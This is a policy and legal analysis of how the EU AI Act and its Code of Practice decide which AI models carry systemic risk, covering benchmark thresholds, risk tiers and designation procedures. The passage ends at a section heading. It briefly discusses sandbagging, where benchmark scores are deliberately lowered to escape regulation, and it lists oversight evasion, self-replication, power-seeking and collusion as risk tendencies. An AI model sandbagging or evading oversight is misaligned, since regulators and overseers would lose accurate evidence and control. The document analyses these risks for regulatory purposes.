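A company that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to make its model score badly on benchmarks, a practice AI researchers call sandbagging. It could train the model to fail certain tests, or run the tests in a way that does not bring out the model's full ability.

To prevent providers from manipulating their scores, Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and use statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. Every provider would follow the same procedure, in which the model reasons step by step without first seeing worked examples, and its score on each question-and-answer test except MMLU-Pro is the average of three runs. If the regulator got substantially better results using the provider's stated method, those results would be used instead. They also expect providers'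 concern for their reputation to help, because customers read the same benchmarks.

Concern for its reputation probably deters a company from weakening its model across the board, but it is less of a safeguard against a small shortfall on one test. Qwen2.5-72B would have fallen below GPT-4o's score if it had done 3.5 points worse on GPQA-diamond, a difference few customers would notice. The staged shortcut makes this easier still, since a provider that keeps its model at 64% on MMLU-Pro avoids every other test. Occasional checks by the regulator on models whose testing stops early would remove most of the incentive. The paper acknowledges that agent benchmarks are harder to police because results depend heavily on the software around the model. It would require at least a command line, a Python tool and a tool for editing code.

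### Choosing the reference model

The formula ranks models but does not set a cutoff for the most advanced group. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o as the reference model arbitrary and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. The table compares their 33 models against different reference models.

| Reference model | Its score | Models at or above it |
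|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.78 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 13 |

There is no statistical reason to choose one row over another. The choice determines how many companies must carry out systemic-risk assessments, and it is likely to matter far more than the exact weights. The paper leaves the enforcement authority to choose on legal, policy and risk grounds. But Article 3(64) refers only to capabilities, so an authority that picked a weaker reference model because of concerns about risk could face a court challenge.

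The paper recommends reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, each time setting the threshold between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest. This is circular as a way of finding the most advanced models, because someone has to know which they are before setting the threshold. It makes more sense as a way to apply that judgement consistently to new models.

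Six months is also short for EU lawmaking, since the Parliament or the Council can take that long just to object to a delegated act. A basket of tests written into such an act could be out of date by the time it took effect. The act could instead set the method and let the AI Office choose the tests, but then neither the Parliament nor the Council could block a change that brought in ten more companies.

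### Saturation and contamination

The authors thought that, of the suggested tests, HumanEval had plausibly already reached saturation by May 2025 and MMLU-Pro might soon follow. In their sample, o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5. Its overall score across the four tests was 3.11, which was closer to the maximum of 4.90 than to GPT-4o's score.

After nearly two more years of progress, the four question-and-answer tests are of little use for telling the leading models apart. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-Bench-verified had also lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. But if a model does badly on an old benchmark that every leading model does well on, that is still good evidence for a rebuttal.

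A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between the best models without meeting the study's definition of saturation. If 5% of the answers in its key are wrong, the best models may level off near 95% and never come within a point of the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum in such cases, but someone would have to check the questions to find the errors.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. The model may then remember answers instead of working them out. According to *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's technical report confirms that GPT-4's training included data from the MATH benchmark, the source of MATH-level-5. Contamination makes an ordinary model look advanced, which is the opposite effect to sandbagging, so a provider could face extra duties because of careless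 data collection. If the threshold were based on a contaminated reference model, it would be too high, and capable models could escape classification.

Hidden questions are the obvious remedy, and the JRC proposal allows for them. But it also calls for every question to be public so that providers can assess themselves. A regulator could publish one set for self-assessment and keep another for checks, but it would have to write twice as many questions and protect the hidden set.

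### Rating the tasks instead of averaging the scores

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another JRC study, rejects averaging scores across benchmarks because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many answers a model can get right by guessing. A ten-point gain from 90% also means more than one from 30%.

They recommend ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which rates how much each question demands of different abilities. For example, a question may require little searching for information but a lot of logical reasoning. A language model assigns the ratings using detailed scoring guides, and the existing collection has more than 16,000 rated questions.

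To measure a model's logical reasoning, an evaluator groups questions by how much reasoning they require and excludes those that make higher demands on another ability. The model's reasoning level is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Burden and colleagues suggest basing the levels on the share of people who could solve the questions, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question. They report that the ratings also predict quite well which new questions a model will answer correctly.

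The framework is meant for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all, not whether it is among the most advanced. Even so, it would solve some of the PCA method's problems. An evaluator could replace questions that have become too easy with harder ones on the same scale, and a profile of abilities would show when a model is strong in maths but weak elsewhere. But the Commission would still have to choose a threshold, and the human scale gets harder to calibrate at the top, where the leading models are and where only one person in 100,000 might solve a question.

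### What general ability leaves out

A capability score does not measure how dangerous a model is. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether their method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51. Vanschoren, one of the three authors, examines harm in a separate JRC study.

Vanschoren (2025) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model below the frontier may still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and that a highly capable model need not be high-risk. He proposes a "dual-trigger" system based on general capability and safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour directly. All models would first take cheap capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis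 would then take more expensive tests for specific risks.

Safety benchmarks fit the Act less well than capability benchmarks do, because a weak model with harmful tendencies does not meet Article 51(1)(a), however badly it scores. The Commission could at most cite safety benchmark results as part of a case for designation.

Many safety benchmarks also measure the wrong thing for classification. AI Luminate, a set of tests from the industry group MLCommons, for example, measures how well a model resists dangerous or illegal requests in 12 categories. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time. But a model that refuses may still have the dangerous knowledge, and under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, safeguards do not count against classification. A classification test would have to measure what the model can do with its refusals removed.

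Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of them very narrow, and does not claim that the tools are ready. Cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One manipulation test is a game in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money.

Prandi and colleagues tried to measure the gap. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, mostly ones that developers use in public reports, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which of the capabilities and tendencies in the Code of Practice each question tests. On 597 questions that human experts also labelled, the model's labels agreed well with the experts', with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is the maximum) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

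| What the Code lists | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
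| Automated AI research | 0 |

When the researchers grouped these results by the Code's four systemic risks, 88.2% of the questions related to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The manipulation figure overstates coverage because almost all of those questions are about hallucination and bias, and only about one question in 300 tests manipulation itself.

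The study overstates the gap in one respect because it omits some benchmarks. It excluded coding and maths benchmarks such as HumanEval as less relevant to safety, and it did not include specialised tests for hacking or biology, so other benchmarks may test for abilities that these six do not cover. The study also understates the gap by counting questions generously. It usually counts a factual question in MMLU, the older version of MMLU-Pro, as a test of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement. Most of the 9,502 questions it counts as testing work with images or sound only describe a picture in words.

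These results are more a warning that the JRC basket could miss models with uneven abilities than a reason to reject it. The basket will find dangerous models without testing their hacking or biological skills if those skills rise along with general ability. But training a middling model specifically to break into computer systems may barely change its overall score. The full basket does include MLE-Bench, which bears on automated AI research, one of the abilities for which the study had no questions.

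Text and code benchmarks cannot usefully measure some models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, meets or exceeds many of the criteria that the Act associates with systemic risk, though it acknowledges that the Act is ambiguous about whether biological models are general-purpose. Even if ESM3 is general-purpose, MMLU-Pro and HumanEval would not usefully measure its capabilities. A regulator would need separate tests for such models and a separate definition of the frontier.

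Outside researchers have begun to sort existing tests by the Code's categories. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents an index that grades 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks. The researchers ran each item as written, reworded with the same intent, and built into a longer task for an agent. Users of the index can switch between average and worst-case results and change the weight of capability in a rating. Choosing these settings takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a reference model, but here anyone can see how each choice changes the ratings.

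### Official work since the proposal

As of early December 2026, the Commission has not adopted a basket of benchmarks, a formula or a reference model for Article 51(1)(a). Its later work on capabilities has mostly concerned other questions.

In 2026 staff of the AI Office and the JRC published a paper in *Science* on proportionality in AI risk evaluations. According to the European Commission, the paper came out of a workshop that the office held in April 2025. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the office gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The overview suggests that the office follows the frontier closely, but it does not show which scores would place a provider's model at the frontier.

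The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a company for an extended period. The workshop covers how to assess the risks of models with systemic risk, not how to decide which models belong in that group.

EU-funded research may produce new tests. A call for proposals on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, covers benchmarks and tools for evaluating general-purpose AI, including ways to forecast new capabilities and to assess those with a significant economic impact or potential for misuse.

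## How the Code of Practice uses high-impact capabilities

The Commission has not said which test scores show high-impact capabilities, but companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice already have to use the concept to decide which risks to examine. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "model" throughout as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The chapter therefore starts from the Act's classification and contains no test of whether it is right.

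Under the Code, a company has to approve a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The framework describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risks.

### From sorting models to sorting risks

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory follows a structured process to identify its model's systemic risks, then adds four risks that the Code lists for all signatories. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal article, calls those four a "mandatory floor".

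The signatory first compiles a broad list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It then analyses each risk and keeps the systemic ones. Appendix 1.2.1 lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, taken from the Act's definition. One is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

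Article 51 uses high-impact capabilities to separate the most advanced models from the rest. Under the Code, the model has already been classified, and the signatory assesses whether a particular risk depends on the abilities of the most advanced models. The term has both uses because the Act uses it to classify models and to define systemic risk.

Suppose a company lists two risks for its new model: inventing court cases when it gives legal advice, and finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software. Much weaker models also invent court cases, perhaps more often, so the company could probably drop that risk even if the model had 100 million users. If only the strongest models can reliably find and exploit the flaws, the company has to keep that risk, write scenarios for it, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.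 For the invented court cases, it only has to describe to the AI Office how it identified systemic risks.

### How specific a risk has to be

Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read "specific to the high-impact capabilities":

- **By category:** weaker models must not pose that kind of risk at all. Few risks would qualify, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
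- **By level:** the probability and severity of harm, taken together, must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
- **By presence:** the risk must come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share it. Producing text would be enough, so false statements and large-scale discrimination could count.

They would prefer the broadest reading, by presence, but conclude that the Act requires the reading by level. The reading by level fits Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capabilities.

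The Code's wording supports that conclusion. Under recital (i), signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in light of the probability and severity of harm. Appendix 1.2.2 lists six "contributing characteristics", one of which is that the risk grows with capabilities or may emerge at the frontier. A risk that already exists in weaker models can have this characteristic.

The other contributing characteristics are that the risk grows with the number of people a model reaches, develops too fast for safeguards to keep up, triggers further risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm. These characteristics inform the analysis, but the Code does not require a minimum number of them. In a template for company frameworks, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the four listed risks as having cascading effects, asymmetric impact "and/or"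 difficulty of containment.

The Code does not specify how much higher a risk must be in the most advanced models, so two signatories could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence on discrimination. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. The Code leaves companies to resolve much of that uncertainty themselves.

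Hacker and colleagues also object to the requirement that a risk affect the EU market, because discrimination can violate people's dignity without a clear economic effect. They suggest reading "market" broadly, to include the fundamental rights that EU law protects within it. Article 3(65) partly supports this reading, since it lists harm to fundamental rights as one way a risk can affect the market.

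### Capabilities and other sources of risk

Appendix 1.3.1 lists 14 capabilities that may give rise to systemic risk:

- Attacks and weapons: offensive cyber capabilities, and capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
- Harm to people's rights and judgement: causing persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, and manipulating, persuading or deceiving.
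- Autonomy: operating autonomously, learning new tasks, planning far ahead, reasoning about itself, evading human oversight, replicating or improving itself, and automating AI research.
- Means of acting: processing several kinds of data, using tools, and controlling physical systems.

This list is probably the closest the official texts come to naming high-impact capabilities, but it would make a poor checklist for classification because Samwald and colleagues don't specify a level for each capability, and many ordinary models can process images or use tools. Prandi and colleagues also found that existing benchmarks cover several of these capabilities badly.

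The appendix adds ten tendencies, such as showing discriminatory bias, stating falsehoods, seeking power and colluding with other models. It also lists 13 features of a model or its surroundings, including how many users it has, how the company releases it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Two models with the same capabilities can therefore pose different systemic risks under the Code, for example if anyone can download one but the other runs only on its developer's servers.

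### The four risks every signatory must assess

Appendix 1.4 lists the risks that no signatory can leave out:

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to obtain or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
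- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory has to assess these risks without first showing that they are specific to its model's capabilities. A provider can cite its model's weakness in chemistry and biology to argue against classification, but once the model is classified, the provider still has to assess CBRN risk. It can do so in less depth, because the Code requires scrutiny proportionate to the risk.

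The list also guards against a version of what Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem", in which a model loses its classification only because newer ones are better. Once cheap models become as good at some harmful task as the leading ones, the risk is arguably no longer specific to high-impact capabilities. The four listed risks stay compulsory when that happens, but a risk to privacy or the environment might no longer qualify under the analysis.

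### Similarly safe or safer models

Companies often release a smaller or slightly changed version of a model they have already assessed. Appendix 2 of the Code lets them rely partly on the earlier assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time.

To serve as the reference for a risk, a model has to meet these conditions:

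- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
- The signatory knows enough about it. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. For another company's model, the signatory must have all the information that a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
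- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet conditions of its own:

- The signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory can disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
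- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

The signatory also has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

The Code generously lets models released before July 2025 serve as references without any assessment under it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of the time. Each could be a reference for its own developer's later models. This spares companies from assessing old models retroactively, but it relies largely on trust that those models are safe.

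If a model qualifies, its provider does not have to use independent external evaluators for that risk, before release or for monitoring afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of the model's report. Qualifying models are also exempt from the requirement to publish a summary of the report, but the Code is unclear on whether qualifying for one risk is enough. Requiring a model to qualify for every risk would make more sense, since the summary covers the whole model.

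The provider still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a full report that justifies the comparison with the reference model. If that model loses its reference status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The Code's security commitment exempts a model from protection against theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from such a model. However, the Code does not specify how to compare models with different strengths, such as one that is worse than the downloadable model overall but better at virology.

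### A model can pass one comparison and fail the other

The guidelines and Appendix 2 both compare a model's capabilities with those of other models, but in different ways.

| | Classification under the guidelines | "Similarly safe or safer" under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The most advanced models of any company | One reference model that the signatory knows well |
| Subject | Capabilities in general | One systemic risk at a time |
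| What counts as a model | All versions from one large pre-training run | A single version |
| Safeguards | Do not count | Count |
| Who decides | The Commission | The signatory, which justifies its decision to the AI Office |
| If the comparison favours the provider | No additional duties | Lighter duties |

The invented scores below show how the results can differ. Company A has already completed the full assessment for its flagship model, while company B has had one weaker model on the market since 2024.

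| Model | Hacking test | Virology test |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's flagship | 82% | 74% |
| Company A's new small model | 79% | 72% |
| Company B's earlier model | 24% | 31% |
| Company B's new model | 35% | 43% |
| Leading models from other companies | 78–85% | 70–77% |

Company A's small model scores below the flagship on both tests. If it meets the other conditions, it counts as "similarly safe or safer" for cyber offence and CBRN, and the company does not need external evaluators for those risks. But the company would struggle to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because it matches the leading models.

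Company B's new model is far behind the leaders, so B has a good case for a rebuttal, but the model clearly beats B's earlier one and so fails the Code's comparison. If B has signed the Code and releases the model while the Commission is still considering its arguments, it has to look for external evaluators, even though Company A does not have to for a model that is much better at hacking. B could avoid this by using a stronger model as its reference, but it is unlikely to have enough inside information about a competitor's model. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support.

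Later training can change the result for one risk without changing it for others. If company A trains its small model further and the hacking score rises to 88%, the model no longer qualifies for cyber offence but may still qualify for CBRN.

### How the drafts changed

The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third in March 2025. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission, and the final version has ten.

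The treatment of fundamental rights changed the most between drafts of the Code. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes that the early drafts included infringements of fundamental rights in the core definition of systemic risk, and that the third draft moved them to a category that applies only if a provider finds such a risk. The drafters explained that developers cannot know all the later uses of their models, so the companies that build products on those models should be responsible.

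The phrase "high-impact capabilities" was central to this change. According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a statement by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, the drafters read the phrase narrowly, requiring a causal link between those capabilities and a risk. They moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list and removed environmental risks.

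The final text is a compromise. It replaces the optional list with a process that every signatory must follow, and the examples of risks to consider include discrimination, privacy and the environment. But a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a signatory that has considered discrimination can then exclude it on that ground.

The final text broadened the comparison between models, so that a model a company trains from scratch can also qualify. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refers to "safe originator models", and an earlier METR template has a section on "safely derived models". These terms suggest that the new model had to descend from the one the company had already assessed. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft, welcomed avoiding duplicated work for derived models.

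The final chapter also contains less detail on company frameworks. The law firm Paul, Weiss observed that the drafters had emphasized general principles more, and thought the result lacked clarity.

### The argument over fundamental rights

CDT argued that the third draft made rights risks pass two tests: the model had to exceed the Act's threshold, and the risk then had to arise from the model's most advanced capabilities. It pointed out that recital 110 mentions discrimination and privacy, and that providers must report serious incidents that infringe fundamental rights. CAIDP, another civil-society group, also saw the draft as a step away from protecting those rights.

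The drafters answered that other laws deal better with these risks. CDT replied that most of the AI Act's rights protections apply only to certain products, and that the Digital Services Act's risk assessments cover only very large platforms and search engines. A model provider may therefore fall outside both.

These are good arguments for covering rights risks somewhere, but the drafters could not remove the word "specific" from the Act's definition. CDT's evidence that some rights risks grow with capabilities is more useful under the final Code. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who speak it. On the reading by level, a large enough increase in such prejudice would make discrimination a systemic risk.

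Hacker and colleagues still see a fundamental-rights gap in the final Code, because the four risks that companies must assess cover rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation. They would amend the Act so that its definition of systemic risk no longer depends on how advanced a model is, and a separate rule determines which companies have extra duties. The duties could still apply to only a few companies, but those companies would have to examine serious risks even when weaker models also pose them.

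The chairs wanted a narrow scope. They wrote in their statement that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties concern only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". This scope is closer to the wording of the Act, and it lets companies concentrate their most expensive testing on a few severe risks. However, harms that are already common may then get little attention from the companies with the most resources to study them.

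Reactions to the chapter as a whole were more favourable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the chapter would push developers towards measurably safer practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

### Who sets the risk tiers

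For each of the four compulsory risks, a signatory has to define "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do. For other risks, the signatory can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk might begin where a model can help someone with a biology degree produce a known pathogen. Unlike the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, that level stays the same when competitors release better models.

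The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

Critics object that the companies choose the tiers themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs*, argues that providers present value judgements as technical decisions. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. This avoids underestimating a dangerous model, and Martino Lena considers it defensible. But a company that counted refusals as failures could place the same model in a lower tier.

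The final Code also seems to have weakened one limit on this freedom. CDT had welcomed the third draft's requirement that companies define an *unacceptable* tier for each compulsory risk, which it compared to a red line. The final text requires companies to define a tier that the model has not reached, but a company whose model reaches the top tier can add another above it. The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria.

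However, companies must justify how their tiers keep risks acceptable and include a safety margin, for instance in case their tests didn't reveal everything a model can do. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, and independent evaluators test most new models. Fixed tiers set by a regulator could also become outdated quickly, and Martino Lena herself considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic at the current pace of development.

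This answers the criticism that companies can choose any tiers they like, but it does not make different companies' tiers comparable. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements, and that each company explain its choice at each one. The office could then compare how two companies treat refusals, even if it left the choice to them.

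## How the AI Office can check and designate models

Classification starts with a provider's own count of its compute and usually with its own notification. The Commission may never learn of a model whose provider miscounts or fails to notify. It may also miss a model that matches the leading ones after less than 10^25 FLOP of training, because it doesn't expect the provider to notify. The Act lets the Commission designate such models and gives it powers to collect the evidence.

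### When no notification arrives

If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and does not notify the Commission, the law still presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the additional duties apply from the moment the model meets that condition. Failing to notify is a separate breach, for which the Commission can fine the company.

Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a company that carefully estimated and documented its compute should not be fined if the estimate turns out slightly too low, though its model could still be classified. A company that knowingly left out part of its compute could not rely on this defence.

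The Commission does not regard a provider as having done anything wrong if its 6 × 10^24 FLOP model matches the leading models. In practice, nothing changes for the provider until the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

### The two kinds of designation

In paragraphs 43 to 47 of its guidelines, the European Commission separates designation for failure to notify from designation for equivalent capabilities or impact.

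| | Failure to notify | Equivalent capabilities or impact |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 52(1) | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) |
| Trigger | The model has high-impact capabilities and its provider breached the duty to notify | The Commission finds the model equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII |
| Additional duties begin | When the model met the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
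| Fine for not notifying | Possible | No |
| Ways to contest | Court | Court, or reassessment after six months |

The starting date can determine whether a provider has already breached the additional duties when the Commission designates its model. If a model crossed the threshold in March and the Commission designates it in November for failure to notify, the provider has been under those duties for eight months and has probably breached several of them. Under the Annex XIII route, the duties would start only in November, so the provider would have no earlier breaches to answer for.

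The Act's wording is broader than the guidelines'. Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate any model "presenting systemic risks" that it was not notified about, and does not mention a breach. On that wording, the Commission could use the first route even for the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model. Paragraph 45 of the guidelines reserves that route for providers that broke their obligation, which is fairer to a company that followed the Commission's own advice not to notify.

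A provider asking for reassessment of an Annex XIII designation needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. For example, a model that the Commission designates in 2026 for matching the most advanced models may be ordinary by 2028, and its provider can then ask for release from the additional duties. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again after another six months. A provider that thinks the decision was wrong from the start has to go to court, normally within two months.

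The guidelines offer no reassessment to a provider designated for failing to notify. Such a provider also seems to lose the normal chance to rebut the presumption, since Article 52(2) lets it present arguments only "with its notification". It should still have the right to be heard before it is designated. But a company with a mediocre 2 × 10^25 FLOP model would be in a much better position if it had notified and contested the presumption at once.

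### What the Commission weighs under Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists the criteria for the second kind of designation:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, including specific types such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each
- benchmark results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
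- whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria and sets no minimum number that a model must meet. Its only figure is 10,000 business users, which a popular model could pass without being close to the frontier. Passing it would establish a high impact due to reach, but the Commission would still have to explain why this impact is *equivalent* to that of the most advanced models.

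The Commission would rely mainly on the benchmark criterion to designate the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model. It has no official set of tests, so it would have to choose some, justify the choice in its decision and probably defend it in court. A company designated this way could fairly object that nobody had told it in advance which scores mattered.

### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

A designation can start with a qualified alert from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. It advises on classification and evaluation methods, and its members' fields include measuring compute.

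Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. The panel must name a contact point at the provider and give the facts and reasons behind its suspicion. The Commission then informs the AI Board and may use its investigative powers. An alert does not classify the model or oblige the Commission to designate it.

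Article 52(4) and paragraph 44 of the guidelines link designation only to alerts on the first ground, a concrete risk, although an alert that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 would seem a more natural starting point. This should rarely matter, since the Commission can always take up such an alert on its own initiative.

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But it did not appoint the experts until June 2026, so for about ten months of that year no panel existed to send alerts.

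The panel now includes people who know the classification problem well. Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi co-wrote JRC studies on capability and on modified models, and Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio helped draft the Code's safety chapter. Their expertise should make alerts better argued, but the panel may sometimes advise on methods its own members proposed.

### ESM3 as a candidate below the line

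ESM3 is a family of models developed by EvolutionaryScale for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, shape or biological function, and the model fills in what is missing. The three versions have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, and EvolutionaryScale offers the other two through an online interface with safety filters.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* begins by dividing a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. The paper acknowledges that these ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation. No experiment supports them. The paper also cites a 2025 review by Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much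 to real-world risk.

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, so the paper first considers whether ESM3 is general-purpose. It relies on recital 98's threshold of a billion parameters, which even the smallest version exceeds. But ESM3 works only with proteins, so it doesn't meet the Commission's criterion, which covers models that generate language, images or video. The paper concludes that the guidelines offer no clear way to classify ESM3.

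That conclusion is too pessimistic. Paragraph 20 of the guidelines makes an exception for models that are general despite missing the criterion, whether they miss it because of their compute or their type of output. The paper does not discuss this exception. It also argues that if a model that sings lyrics does not qualify, a model with no human language "plainly cannot". But the music model in the Commission's example fails because its tasks are narrow. ESM3's providers would also have to address whether its tasks are narrow, and it is debatable whether predicting structures, generating sequences and annotating functions are distinct tasks or variations on one.

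The paper's compute figure needs correcting too. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens. The short formula gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is about 165 times less. For the 98-billion-parameter version it gives 4.5 × 10^23, and that would reach the published figure if training went through the data a little more than twice. The figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest version. The open version, which worries the paper most because anyone can run it without filters, would then fall well short even of the 10^23 FLOP criterion.

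If the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, the second stage would be easier. Annex XIII names biological sequences and refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, which supports comparing ESM3 with other protein models rather than with chatbots. The paper mostly equates high-impact capabilities with help in developing a weapon, but the Act defines them by comparison with the most advanced models. The paper's evidence that ESM3 is at the frontier of protein design dates from 2024, so the Commission would need newer evidence.

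Designation therefore looks legally possible for the largest version and doubtful for the smallest. Each version seems to come from its own training run, so the Commission would probably have to designate them separately. The Commission could not recall copies of the open version that people have already downloaded. Since ESM3 was available before August 2025, its provider could argue that it has until August 2027 to comply.

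The paper suggests combining designation with revised guidelines, which could include a test that recognises generality within a specialised field. The Commission could revise the guidelines on its own, but the change might also bring in other biological models, such as AlphaFold, that present different risks. The paper also suggests letting the Commission designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose, which would require amending the Act, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls. Amending the Act would fit the problem best, since the paper's concern is what ESM3 could help someone do, however narrow its range of tasks.

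### Powers to ask, test and fine

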